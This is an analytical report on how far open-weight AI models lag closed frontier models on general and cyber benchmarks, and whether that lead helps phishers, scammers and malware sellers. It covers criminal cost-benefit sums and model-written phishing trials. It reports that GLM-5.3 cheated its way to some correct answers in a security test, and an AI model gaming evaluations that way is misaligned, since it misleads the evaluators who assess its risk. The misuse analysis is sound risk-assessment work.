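# Whether the lead of frontier AI models over open-weight models matters for phishing, fraud and malware

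## What it means for a capability lead to matter

Large language models learn from huge amounts of text to write, translate, converse and produce working code. The most capable models at any given time, called frontier models, are in practice closed, meaning that people can use them only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best of these trail the frontier by some months. Whether that lead helps ordinary criminals is relevant to two ongoing disputes, over how tightly developers should restrict their best models and whether they should publish capable models at all.

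### Closed and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and the model uses to turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes increasing levels of access to them. A developer can keep a model to itself, offer it through an app, let programmers send it requests from their own software, let customers adjust it on the developer's machines, or release the weights. A model is open-weight if its developer releases the weights and closed otherwise.

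The company behind a closed model can see what people ask it. The company can also filter requests, ban accounts, train the model to refuse, and withdraw it. These measures are called safeguards. A developer loses most of this control once people download a model's weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that users of open weights can retrain a model until it no longer refuses, that the developer does not by default see what they do with it, and that nobody can recall the copies.

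Open-weight models are free to download, but running them costs money. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than a home computer can hold. A criminal without a server can rent one, or pay a hosting company that runs open-weight models for its customers. The lag also varies by task. On a test of building exploits (code that uses a software flaw to take control of a system), Kimi K3 beat every earlier open-weight model but still finished well behind closed frontier models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

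### Who the criminals are

Phishing crews send messages that appear to come from a bank, a parcel service or an employer, and collect passwords or payments from the people who fall for them. They want a model that can write a lot of plausible text in the victim's language. Staff at scam operations pose as a lover or an investment adviser and talk to a victim for days or months before taking any money, so a model is useful to them if it can keep many conversations going without victims realizing that it is a model.

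Malware sellers write harmful programs and sell or rent them. A typical product is the infostealer, which copies saved passwords from a victim's machine. These sellers want code that works and that they can rewrite quickly once antivirus firms recognise the old version. Ransomware affiliates break into company networks, use a ransomware group's software to lock or steal files, and keep a share of the ransom. They find it hard to break in and then to sort through what they have taken.

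Few of the people who commit these crimes carry out every step themselves. Europol's *Organised Crime Online* (2025) describes a "crime-as-a-service" economy in which dark-web markets sell stolen data, intrusion services and criminal hosting. Analysts at Google found that the underground market for AI tools matured in 2025, with products for phishing, writing malware and finding software flaws. ASIS's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime* reports that fraud is the fastest-growing area of organised crime, according to Europol's 2026 assessment, and puts fraud losses in the EU at $64.1 billion for 2025.

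*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) sketches the typical offender as a group that is technically competent, wants profit, and is short of both money and working hours. Such a group can launch one crude attack on very many victims or work carefully on a rich target, but it rarely has the resources to do both. Spies and saboteurs have different aims and budgets, so the reasoning below would need changes to apply to them.

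### Uplift, and uplift over what

Uplift is how much better, faster or cheaper someone does a task with a model than without it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify it for nine kinds of attack. They estimate yearly damage from four factors: how many actors try the attack, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. They first estimate these factors for a world with little or no AI, then estimate how each changes as models score higher on security benchmarks. For the second step, they used nine human specialists for one scenario and language models in the role of specialists for the others. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time raised expected damage, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise. They advise against basing decisions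 on the exact figures.

An estimate of this kind compares using AI with not using it, but a criminal at the end of 2026 does not face that choice. Even with perfect figures, the estimate would not measure the value of the lead. That value depends on marginal uplift, which is what a frontier model adds beyond the best alternative the person already has.

The idea of measuring added risk comes from the debate over open models, in which Kapoor and colleagues asked how much risk an open model adds beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They found that six of the seven misuse studies they examined had skipped steps needed for an answer. This report instead asks how much risk a closed model adds when open-weight models are already available, and the choice of baseline matters just as much. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*,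 compare AI with traditional attack methods and use "frontier AI" for foundation models and agents in general, so they count a scam email from a free model the same as one from the best closed model. That is a sensible way to study AI's overall effect on security, but it cannot isolate the effect of the lead. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that a shared baseline is often hard to establish.

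A criminal who cannot use a frontier model has four main fallbacks. The most obvious is an open-weight model. An older closed model may be cheap and good enough, though its safeguards still apply. A hired specialist charges a fee but can do things that no downloadable model can. A bought kit requires no skill with AI. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) predicts that this kind of packaging will matter more than brilliance, and that many criminals will pay for AI-enhanced services while few will ever discover a new flaw. The frontier model should be compared with whichever fallback would earn the criminal the most.

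*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) formalizes the same idea, that withholding a model delays only those who lack a substitute. Commey gives each route to a substitute a rate λ, so the average wait along that route is 1/λ. Because only the earliest arrival counts, the rates of independent routes add. If a rival's release, resold access and stolen weights would each take a year on average, the average wait for the first of them is four months. The formula could understate the wait because it treats the routes as independent, while a developer that tightens its security may close two of them at once.

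Commey also holds that a substitute is adequate only for a stated task. A model can replace another at finding flaws but not at carrying out an intrusion, so whether the lead helps cybercriminals depends on the task. It also depends on the attacker. Zhang wants evaluators to specify each imagined attacker's skill, money and time, and these also determine which fallbacks are available, so a lone beginner may have none except the kit.

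### A risk rating that depends on other models

Some developers already judge their own models this way. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam, the company's first open-weight model, "Limited" for cyber offence. By the company's definition, a Limited model causes no material shift in the balance between attack and defence, and no material expansion of threats relative to comparable open-weight models. A "Critical" rating requires the model to contribute decisively to a severe attack on infrastructure or to a broad erosion of defences, in a way that would have been impossible with an already released open model or with a frontier model that lacks robust safeguards.

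The evidence came largely from 50 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a test system and retrieve a hidden string. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but did not solve the only expert one. The two strongest models in the comparison solved 31 of the 50. Based on these results, Reflection AI placed Beam in line with its open-weight peers. It also weighed wider considerations, including the benefit of open release to defenders.

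A rating of this kind can change while the model stays the same. If Beam had come out two years earlier, the same scores would have put it far ahead of every open model. Bengio and colleagues warn that increases in risk that look acceptable one release at a time can compound into a large one. This is a fair objection to using marginal risk as the only rule for releases, but a weaker objection to using it to assess what one criminal gains from one model at one date.

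### The expected-return test

For someone who works for money, the comparison comes down to a sum:

expected return = attempts × chance of success × average take − cost

Carlini and colleagues use a similar formula, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. The terms here also match three kinds of uplift that Murray and colleagues distinguish. Volume uplift means more attempts, efficacy uplift means a better chance of success, and target uplift means richer or better-defended victims, which affects the average take. Cost includes fees, hardware, wages, and the hours spent getting around refusals and replacing banned accounts.

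The lead matters when a criminal's return with the frontier model clearly exceeds the return from their best alternative, which may be an open-weight model, some other option, or not attacking at all. The difference has to be clear because the inputs are rough and switching tools is a nuisance. If an attack loses money with either model, the lead doesn't matter, even if the loss is smaller with the frontier model.

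The difference between the two returns can disappear in several ways. One is that the task is saturated, meaning that a better model no longer raises success at it. Most models solved all or nearly all of Reflection AI's easy challenges, so those hardly separated strong models from weak ones, while no model solved more than six of the 14 hard ones. Crime also saturates earlier than most legitimate work because it tolerates more errors. A bank could not run its payments on a model whose errors made one in ten fail. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker with that failure rate loses a tenth of the value and can keep using the tool.

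A frontier model's greater skill is no use to someone if the model refuses the request or costs too much. Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron for passwords and other secrets. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 to run and found slightly more than 300 passwords, with just under 70% of its hits correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct, for roughly $60 to $100. The language model was worth the extra money only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents, assuming that weeding out false hits costs nothing. Prices for both open and closed models have fallen steeply since, so cost is becoming less of an obstacle each year.

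Two cases with invented numbers show how widely the answer can vary. In both, a gang makes 1,000 attempts a month, earns $200 from each success, and would pay $5,000 a month more for the frontier model than for the open one.

In one case, the better model raises the success rate from 50% to 52%. Monthly takings rise from $100,000 to $104,000, but the model costs an extra $5,000 a month, so the gang is $1,000 worse off. In the other case, the success rate rises from 0% to 50% and monthly takings rise from nothing to $100,000. After the same extra cost, the lead is worth $95,000 a month for as long as no open-weight model catches up.

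Both results depend on assumptions about the gang. A gang fifty times the size, paying the same $5,000, would earn an extra $195,000 a month from the two-point rise, so a better model can still be worth buying for a nearly saturated task if the gang is large enough. The gain from raising the success rate from zero is smaller if the gang could have hired someone instead. A specialist who also succeeds half the time and charges $30,000 a month would already leave the gang with $70,000, and the frontier model would add $25,000 to that.

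### When the gain is speed

Success rates don't measure the most common benefit, which is saving time. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* reports OpenAI's finding that malicious users of its models often work faster with methods they already know and seldom gain new abilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) likewise records productivity gains in scouting targets, deceiving people and developing malware. Neither finding distinguishes frontier models from weaker ones, but both suggest that time saved should be calculated separately.

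Suppose a model does a share s of the labour in a criminal operation, and a better model does that same share k times as fast. Let the whole job take one unit of time at first. The part outside the model still takes 1 − s, the model's part shrinks from s to s/k, and the job as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

This is Amdahl's law from computer engineering. If an operation does half its work with a model (s = 0.5) and switches to one that is twice as fast (k = 2), its overall pace rises by a factor of 1/0.75, a gain of a third. If it does only a tenth of its work with a model (s = 0.1), the same switch gains about 5%. At s = 0.5, even an infinitely fast model can only double the pace, because people still have to do the other half of the work.

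Speed raises the expected return by allowing more attempts. If labour was the bottleneck and there are still enough victims, the invented gang with its 50% success rate goes from 1,000 attempts a month to about 1,333 and takes in some $33,000 more, eight times what it gained from two extra points of success. The formula assumes that both models do the same share of the work. If the frontier model can take over steps that the open one leaves to people, it raises s as well as k, and the gain can then well exceed the ceiling implied by the old share.

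## How far open-weight models lag, and how the lag is measured

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed models. Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests and dates.

### How to compute a lag

An evaluator combines many models' results on the same set of tests, or benchmarks, into one score per model and plots the scores against release dates. The closed frontier is a line that steps up whenever a closed model sets a new record. An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as high.

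Raschka (2026) followed these steps in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days (about six months) behind.

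The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it has fallen a day further behind every day since. If each new open leader arrives 64 days behind and stays in the lead for 90 days, someone who always uses the best open model is 109 days behind on average. A lag measured at release therefore understates the lag a typical user experiences.

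The release date can be ambiguous. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 23 October, 12 days before it released the weights. Using that date gives a lag of 52 days, but a criminal who wants to avoid the developer's monitoring has to wait for the weights.

Raschka compares open models only with closed models that the public can use, and notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The comparison with public models is the right one for criminals, unless they can get into a restricted programme or steal a model.

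A lag of this kind also measures the age of the closed models that open ones match today, which is a poor guide to when open models will match today's frontier. In *Prediction*, Dborin forecast that a frontier-level open model would come out on 3 December 2026, the same day for which Raschka found a gap of 93 days.

### General capability

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 the group found that frontier open-weight models trailed by an average of three months, or about 7 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also found a four-month lag for Chinese models.

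The change from three months to four is too small to show that the gap is growing. Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, at about 152, with a confidence range from 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6. Taken alone, the score is compatible with a lag of eight months or with none. The uncertainty in the lag is probably smaller than that, because errors in the scale are likely to affect both models in the same direction, and averaging over several releases reduces the uncertainty further.

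Different indexes can also give different results for the same models. Meta released the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Raschka counts it as 71 days behind the frontier, which is the time since OpenAI had released GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, using its own composite of benchmarks, found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, more than seven months after GPT-4o's release. Even indexes from the same firm can differ. On the Artificial Analysis index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Fable 5.1. On the firm's second index, which is for comparing new releases, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

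### Cyber capability

A general index mostly covers mathematics, science and ordinary programming. Two government bodies have measured the lag on hacking tasks directly. Both tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of the lag. The estimate draws on 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a software flaw, breaking encryption, or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 suit someone technical who knows little about security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner, and 8 an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task.

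The open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also an open model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack from the first foothold onwards. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older that had not been at the cyber frontier. These results set the upper end of AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track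 of a long plan.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result by a different method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber capability on par with that of Opus 4.6, again a lag of four months. Overall, the model matched only GPT-5.2, which was six months older than GLM-5.2, so by CAISI's measure GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general capability.

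Epoch AI's figures from later in the year support the opposite conclusion. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models in October 2026 on a cyber version of the Epoch index. The best open model by then, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier. An earlier Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, found a lag of about 5.7 months on offensive security tasks.

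### Why the cyber figures differ

One reason is that closed models improved sharply soon after the ones that GLM-5.2 was matched with. AISI matched it with closed models from February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains in cyber capability that AISI had seen. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. After a jump like that, an open model can improve quickly and still only match closed models from before the jump, so its lag grows until it reaches the new level of capability. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat these gains.

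GLM-5.3 may have come close to frontier models at building complete exploits. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) described its ability as similar to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had restricted access to Mythos Preview, arguing that such abilities would spread.

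The tests also cover different skills, and the skill tested can determine whether a lag appears at all. Epoch AI built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model constructs exploits, while AISI's tasks range more widely. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3, which beat two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a benchmark for finding known flaws but trailed both on one for building exploits from flaws.

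Evaluators also decide how long a model may work. Lyptus Research measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task it can handle, counted in the hours a human would need. Since 2024 the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 5.7 months, so an open model that is 5.7 months behind handles tasks about half as long. But when the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) instead of two million, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the usual rate, that gain would take about ten months. If open models respond similarly to a higher token limit, a patient criminal could make up for the whole lag by letting an open model run longer.

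Developers can also widen the gap on purpose. Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026). The open model that leads in general capability is therefore not necessarily the one an intruder would choose, and Raschka's three-month figure should not be read as a cyber lag. The joint UK and US test of the earlier Kimi K3 based the model's aggregate cyber score on a single benchmark, which leaves a wide margin of error (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

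Cheating can also inflate an open-weight model's score, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. When the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the model cheated to reach some of its correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

In these results, the cyber lag is roughly four to seven months for most of 2026. It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it narrowed up to the summer, but Epoch AI's October figure is at the top of AISI's range, and the two used different tests.

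### What an older model costs

AISI also compared prices, which count as costs in the expected-return test. A 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are the developers' advertised prices, and a criminal who rents a server to run the weights privately may pay more or less.

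One run on Opus thus cost as much as about 71 runs on V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. A fairer comparison uses only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those tasks, the open models cost less. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a 45th of the $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

Low prices can also make up for some unreliability. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

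1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 71 attempts. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that failures do no harm. These assumptions fit a criminal testing code on a private machine much better than one inside a company's network, where a failed attempt may set off an alarm. Repeated attempts also don't help a model that cannot do the task at all.

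### From months to success rates

A lag in months does not measure how often the older model fails where the newer one succeeds. On Raschka's index, Ergo's lag behind the frontier is nearly twice Kimi K3.1 Pro's in days (177 against 93) but only about one and a half times as large in points (45 against 31), because the frontier does not rise at a steady rate.

CAISI's method makes the link between capability and success explicit. It borrows a model from educational testing called item response theory, which gives every AI model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

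p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits these numbers to the results of many models on many tasks, then scales them so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten.

Suppose a frontier model leads an open one by 400 points, so its odds of success on a task are ten times the open model's. If the open model succeeds 50% of the time, the frontier model succeeds 91% of the time. If the open model succeeds 99% of the time, the frontier model succeeds 99.9% of the time. If the open model succeeds 0.1% of the time, the frontier model succeeds about 1% of the time. The same lead adds 41 percentage points in the first case and less than one in each of the other two.

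CAISI's test results show a similar pattern. GPT-5.5 came out about eight weeks before GLM-5.2, and the gap between their scores ranges from almost nothing to more than 30 points, depending on the test.

| Test, as run by CAISI | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% |
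| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% |
| Difficult hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3% | 70.5% |

CAISI turned off the outer layer of safeguards on the closed models for these capability tests. The public version of GPT-5.5 has that layer on, so its hacking score may overstate how much it would help a criminal.

Working out how long an advantage lasts still requires the lag in months. The hypothetical gang whose success rate rose from 0% to 50% gained $95,000 a month from the frontier model. If an open model catches up after four to seven months, the lead is worth $380,000 to $665,000 to that gang, provided it starts on the day the frontier model comes out. The other gang, whose success rate rose from 50% to 52%, lost money on the better model, and a longer lag would have prolonged the loss.

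### Public and private tests

Most benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on them. An informal 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks therefore treated public and private ones separately. For each benchmark, it measured how long after the first closed model the first open model reached each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. If the private benchmarks are the better guide, the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two.

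Other explanations are possible. The two groups of benchmarks cover different subjects, and all the tests classed as reasoning, where the lag was longest, were private. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some of the private questions had also been exposed to developers of closed models, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

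CAISI's results support the suspicion about public tests, at least for programming. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published. Poor hosting by another company cannot explain this result, because CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers.

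Other errors make open models look worse than they are. AISI believes its setup slightly underestimates them because it made no special effort to get the best out of each one. Small choices can matter. For example, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. A skilled criminal can make such adjustments and also train the weights further for a particular job. A beginner is more likely to get less from an open model than the evaluators did.

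The lag also varies between tasks unrelated to crime. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open models trailed by about seven months. A few months earlier, they trailed by four months on the general index. None of these evaluators measured how far open models lag at persuading a stranger to send money.

### Models that run at home

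Renting a server for a large open-weight model leaves a payment trail and lets the hosting company cut off the customer. A criminal who wants to avoid both needs a model small enough to run on a personal computer, and such models are further behind the frontier. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

If that still holds, a good home computer at the end of 2026 can run a model about as capable as the best closed models from the end of 2025, which were strong at writing and conversation. So a home computer, the slowest of these routes, is enough for any task that a late-2025 model could do well. Someone who needs the abilities that appeared in April 2026 must still rent a server or wait some months longer.

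## Phishing emails: what the click-rate studies show

In experiments, mass phishing emails written by a language model get about as many clicks as those written by people. Emails that a model tailors to each recipient get several times as many clicks and cost a few cents each. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and open-weight models have since caught up with them on general tests. None of the experiments compared a frontier model with an open-weight model of the same date, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether the frontier lead matters for phishing.

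### The steps of a phishing campaign

A phisher first needs a list of addresses and, for personalized emails, some facts about each recipient. The phisher then has to write the emails, send them and get them past spam filters. Finally, the phisher has to turn what victims give away into money, for example by logging in to a stolen mailbox and redirecting a payment.

Language models help most with two of these steps, gathering facts and writing. An agent with a search engine can find a person's employer, projects and colleagues, and a model can then write an email based on them. The other steps depend less on the model. Criminals can copy addresses from a staff directory or buy them. To send email in bulk, they need servers, as well as web domains that mail providers do not yet distrust. Filters check the sender as well as the text, so a well-written email can still be blocked.

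Many phishers rent their technical infrastructure. Tycoon2FA, which Microsoft (2026) describes as a subscription platform, gave its customers infrastructure that could get past some login protections. After an operation disrupted the service, its phishing volume fell by 92%, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). Its customers could still use any language model they liked, but they had lost that infrastructure. Phishers can also already send emails quickly. In the same quarter, one automated campaign reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours.

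### Two trials of personalised emails

Generic phishing sends everyone the same message, while spear phishing tailors it to the recipient. In an early test of model-written phishing, *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models* (2024), Heiding and four co-authors sent emails to 112 participants. GPT-4's emails had click rates of 30 to 44%, compared with 69 to 79% for emails that people wrote using a method based on the psychology of deception.

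A later trial found no such gap. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists around universities, offering a $5 gift card. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers split them at random into four groups:

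- The first group got a generic email adapted from real spam, and 12% clicked its link.
- The second got an email by human experts, and 54% clicked.
- For the third, GPT-4o searched the web for facts about each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email, with no human help. Again 54% clicked.
- For the fourth, people checked and corrected the same system's work, and 56% clicked.

With about 25 people in each group, these rates are rough. The 54% for the automated emails means 14 clicks from 26 people, so the true rate could plausibly be between 35% and 71%. A formatting mistake may also have distorted the human result. It changed how the link looked in 11 of the experts' 24 emails, and 8 of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13.

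The experts also had a harder job in one respect, because they wrote for a wide range of researchers at once, while the automated system wrote about each person's own projects. The trial is good evidence that automated emails can match skilled but fairly general ones, but it doesn't show whether they can match emails from an expert who has studied the target.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, made that comparison on a much larger group, as part of the regular phishing training at a German university with 7,741 employees. Starting with only email addresses, they found public information on about half the staff. Small open-weight models then turned this information into profiles and personalized emails. For 100 employees, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing did the same job by hand, in at most seven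 minutes per person. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o.

| Type of email | Clicks in Heiding and colleagues | Clicks in Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, by a model | not tested | 3.7% |
| Personalised, by models alone | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised, by models with human corrections | 56% | not tested |
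| By a human expert | 54% | 24.2% |

The open-weight models' personalized emails had a click rate of 10%, almost three times that of the generic emails, and it made little difference who had written the generic ones. The researcher's emails had more than twice the click rate of the models' personalized emails. Only 99 of the researcher's emails arrived, so their true click rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even the low end is clearly above the models' 10%.

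The difference between the 54% for closed models and the 10% for open ones is not a reliable measure of the value of the lead, because the two groups of recipients were very different. The volunteers in the first trial had told the researchers what they worked on, and they expected emails. The university staff had regular training and a warning that a phishing exercise was coming. Even expert emails got less than half as many clicks from the staff as from the volunteers.

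Comparing each system with the human writers in its own trial removes some of this difference. The closed models did as well as the experts, while the small open models did about 40% as well as the researcher at the German university. This comparison also unfairly favours the closed models, because that researcher had gathered information on each target and the experts had not.

Other large trials have tested generic emails. Czybik and colleagues' review of earlier work describes a trial by Weinz and colleagues in which more than 30% of recipients clicked on model-written emails, particularly in smaller companies, and these emails sometimes did better than traditional phishing. In another trial, at a university, Bethany and colleagues found that model-written emails could match human-written ones when they appeared to come from inside the organisation.

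### The 54% figure from Microsoft

Many readers will know the 54% figure from Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025*, which gives a click rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails and 12% for standard attempts (Microsoft, 2025). Most of the report's data comes from the company's own operations between July 2024 and June 2025 (PC Gamer, *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often*), so the figure looks like a measurement of real attacks.

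Microsoft's click rates almost certainly come from the trial with 101 volunteers. Both percentages match, as does the accompanying claim that automation can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, for which Microsoft cites the study's 2024 preprint. The two sources therefore count as one piece of evidence, based on 14 clicks from 26 people in one group and 3 clicks from 26 in another.

The figure has also changed in the retelling. The 2026 post on Tycoon2FA calls it a 450% increase in click rates, but a rise from 12% to 54% is a 350% increase. Microsoft's (2025) web page on the 2025 report instead describes AI-driven phishing as three times more effective than traditional campaigns.

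### Repeated tests and a test on older people

Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, has compared AI with its own human specialists several times. Its first test, on more than 53,000 email users, found that people still wrote better phishing emails than ChatGPT (Hoxhunt, 2023). Two years later, AI did better than the specialists, according to Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025).

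| Round | Clicks on AI emails | Clicks on human emails | AI compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 31% less effective |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 10% less effective |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | 24% more effective |

The AI emails drew slightly fewer clicks in 2025 than in 2023. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) points out that they overtook the human emails because clicks on the human emails fell by almost half. All the recipients were customers of Hoxhunt's training, and they may have learned to spot the style of the specialists who wrote the human emails.

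The method also changed. In 2023 Hoxhunt gave ChatGPT 3.5 and its own specialists the same single prompt. Later rounds used an agent that had the recipient's role and country, and part of its task was to improve human-written emails. Hoxhunt does not name the model behind the agent, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from the system around it. The company now sells the agent as part of its training, so it has an interest in concluding that AI phishing has become more dangerous.

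Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (2025) describes how reporters worked with Heiding to test phishing emails on older people. The reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails and chose nine to send to 108 volunteers in the United States. About 11% of the volunteers clicked. According to International Finance, five of the nine emails drew clicks: two from Meta AI, two from Grok and one from Claude. Those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none.

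The result shows that consumer chatbots of 2025 could write phishing emails that work on some older people. It can't be used to rank the chatbots, because each had only one or two emails in the test and the reporters had picked the most promising ones by hand.

### How old the models are

The trials mostly tested models that are now two to four years old.

| Trial | Models | Age in December 2026 | Open weights |
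|---|---|---|---|
| Hoxhunt, 2023 | ChatGPT 3.5 | 4 years | no |
| Heiding and four co-authors | GPT-4 | almost 4 years | no |
| Heiding and colleagues | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 2½ years | no |
| Czybik and colleagues | small versions of Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 | about 2 years | yes |
| Hoxhunt, 2024 and 2025 | not named | unknown | unknown |

Open-weight models have caught up with every closed model named in this table, at least on general benchmarks. Even models that run on a good home computer are probably well ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A criminal would not need a frontier model to repeat the 54% result today.

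The German trial gives more direct evidence. Its models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of today's leading open models, and they did the research and writing on a single graphics card. However, the researchers had trained the email-writing model on examples from GPT-4o, a closed model. The trial is therefore a fair test of what a criminal could run privately, but not of what open models could do without any closed model.

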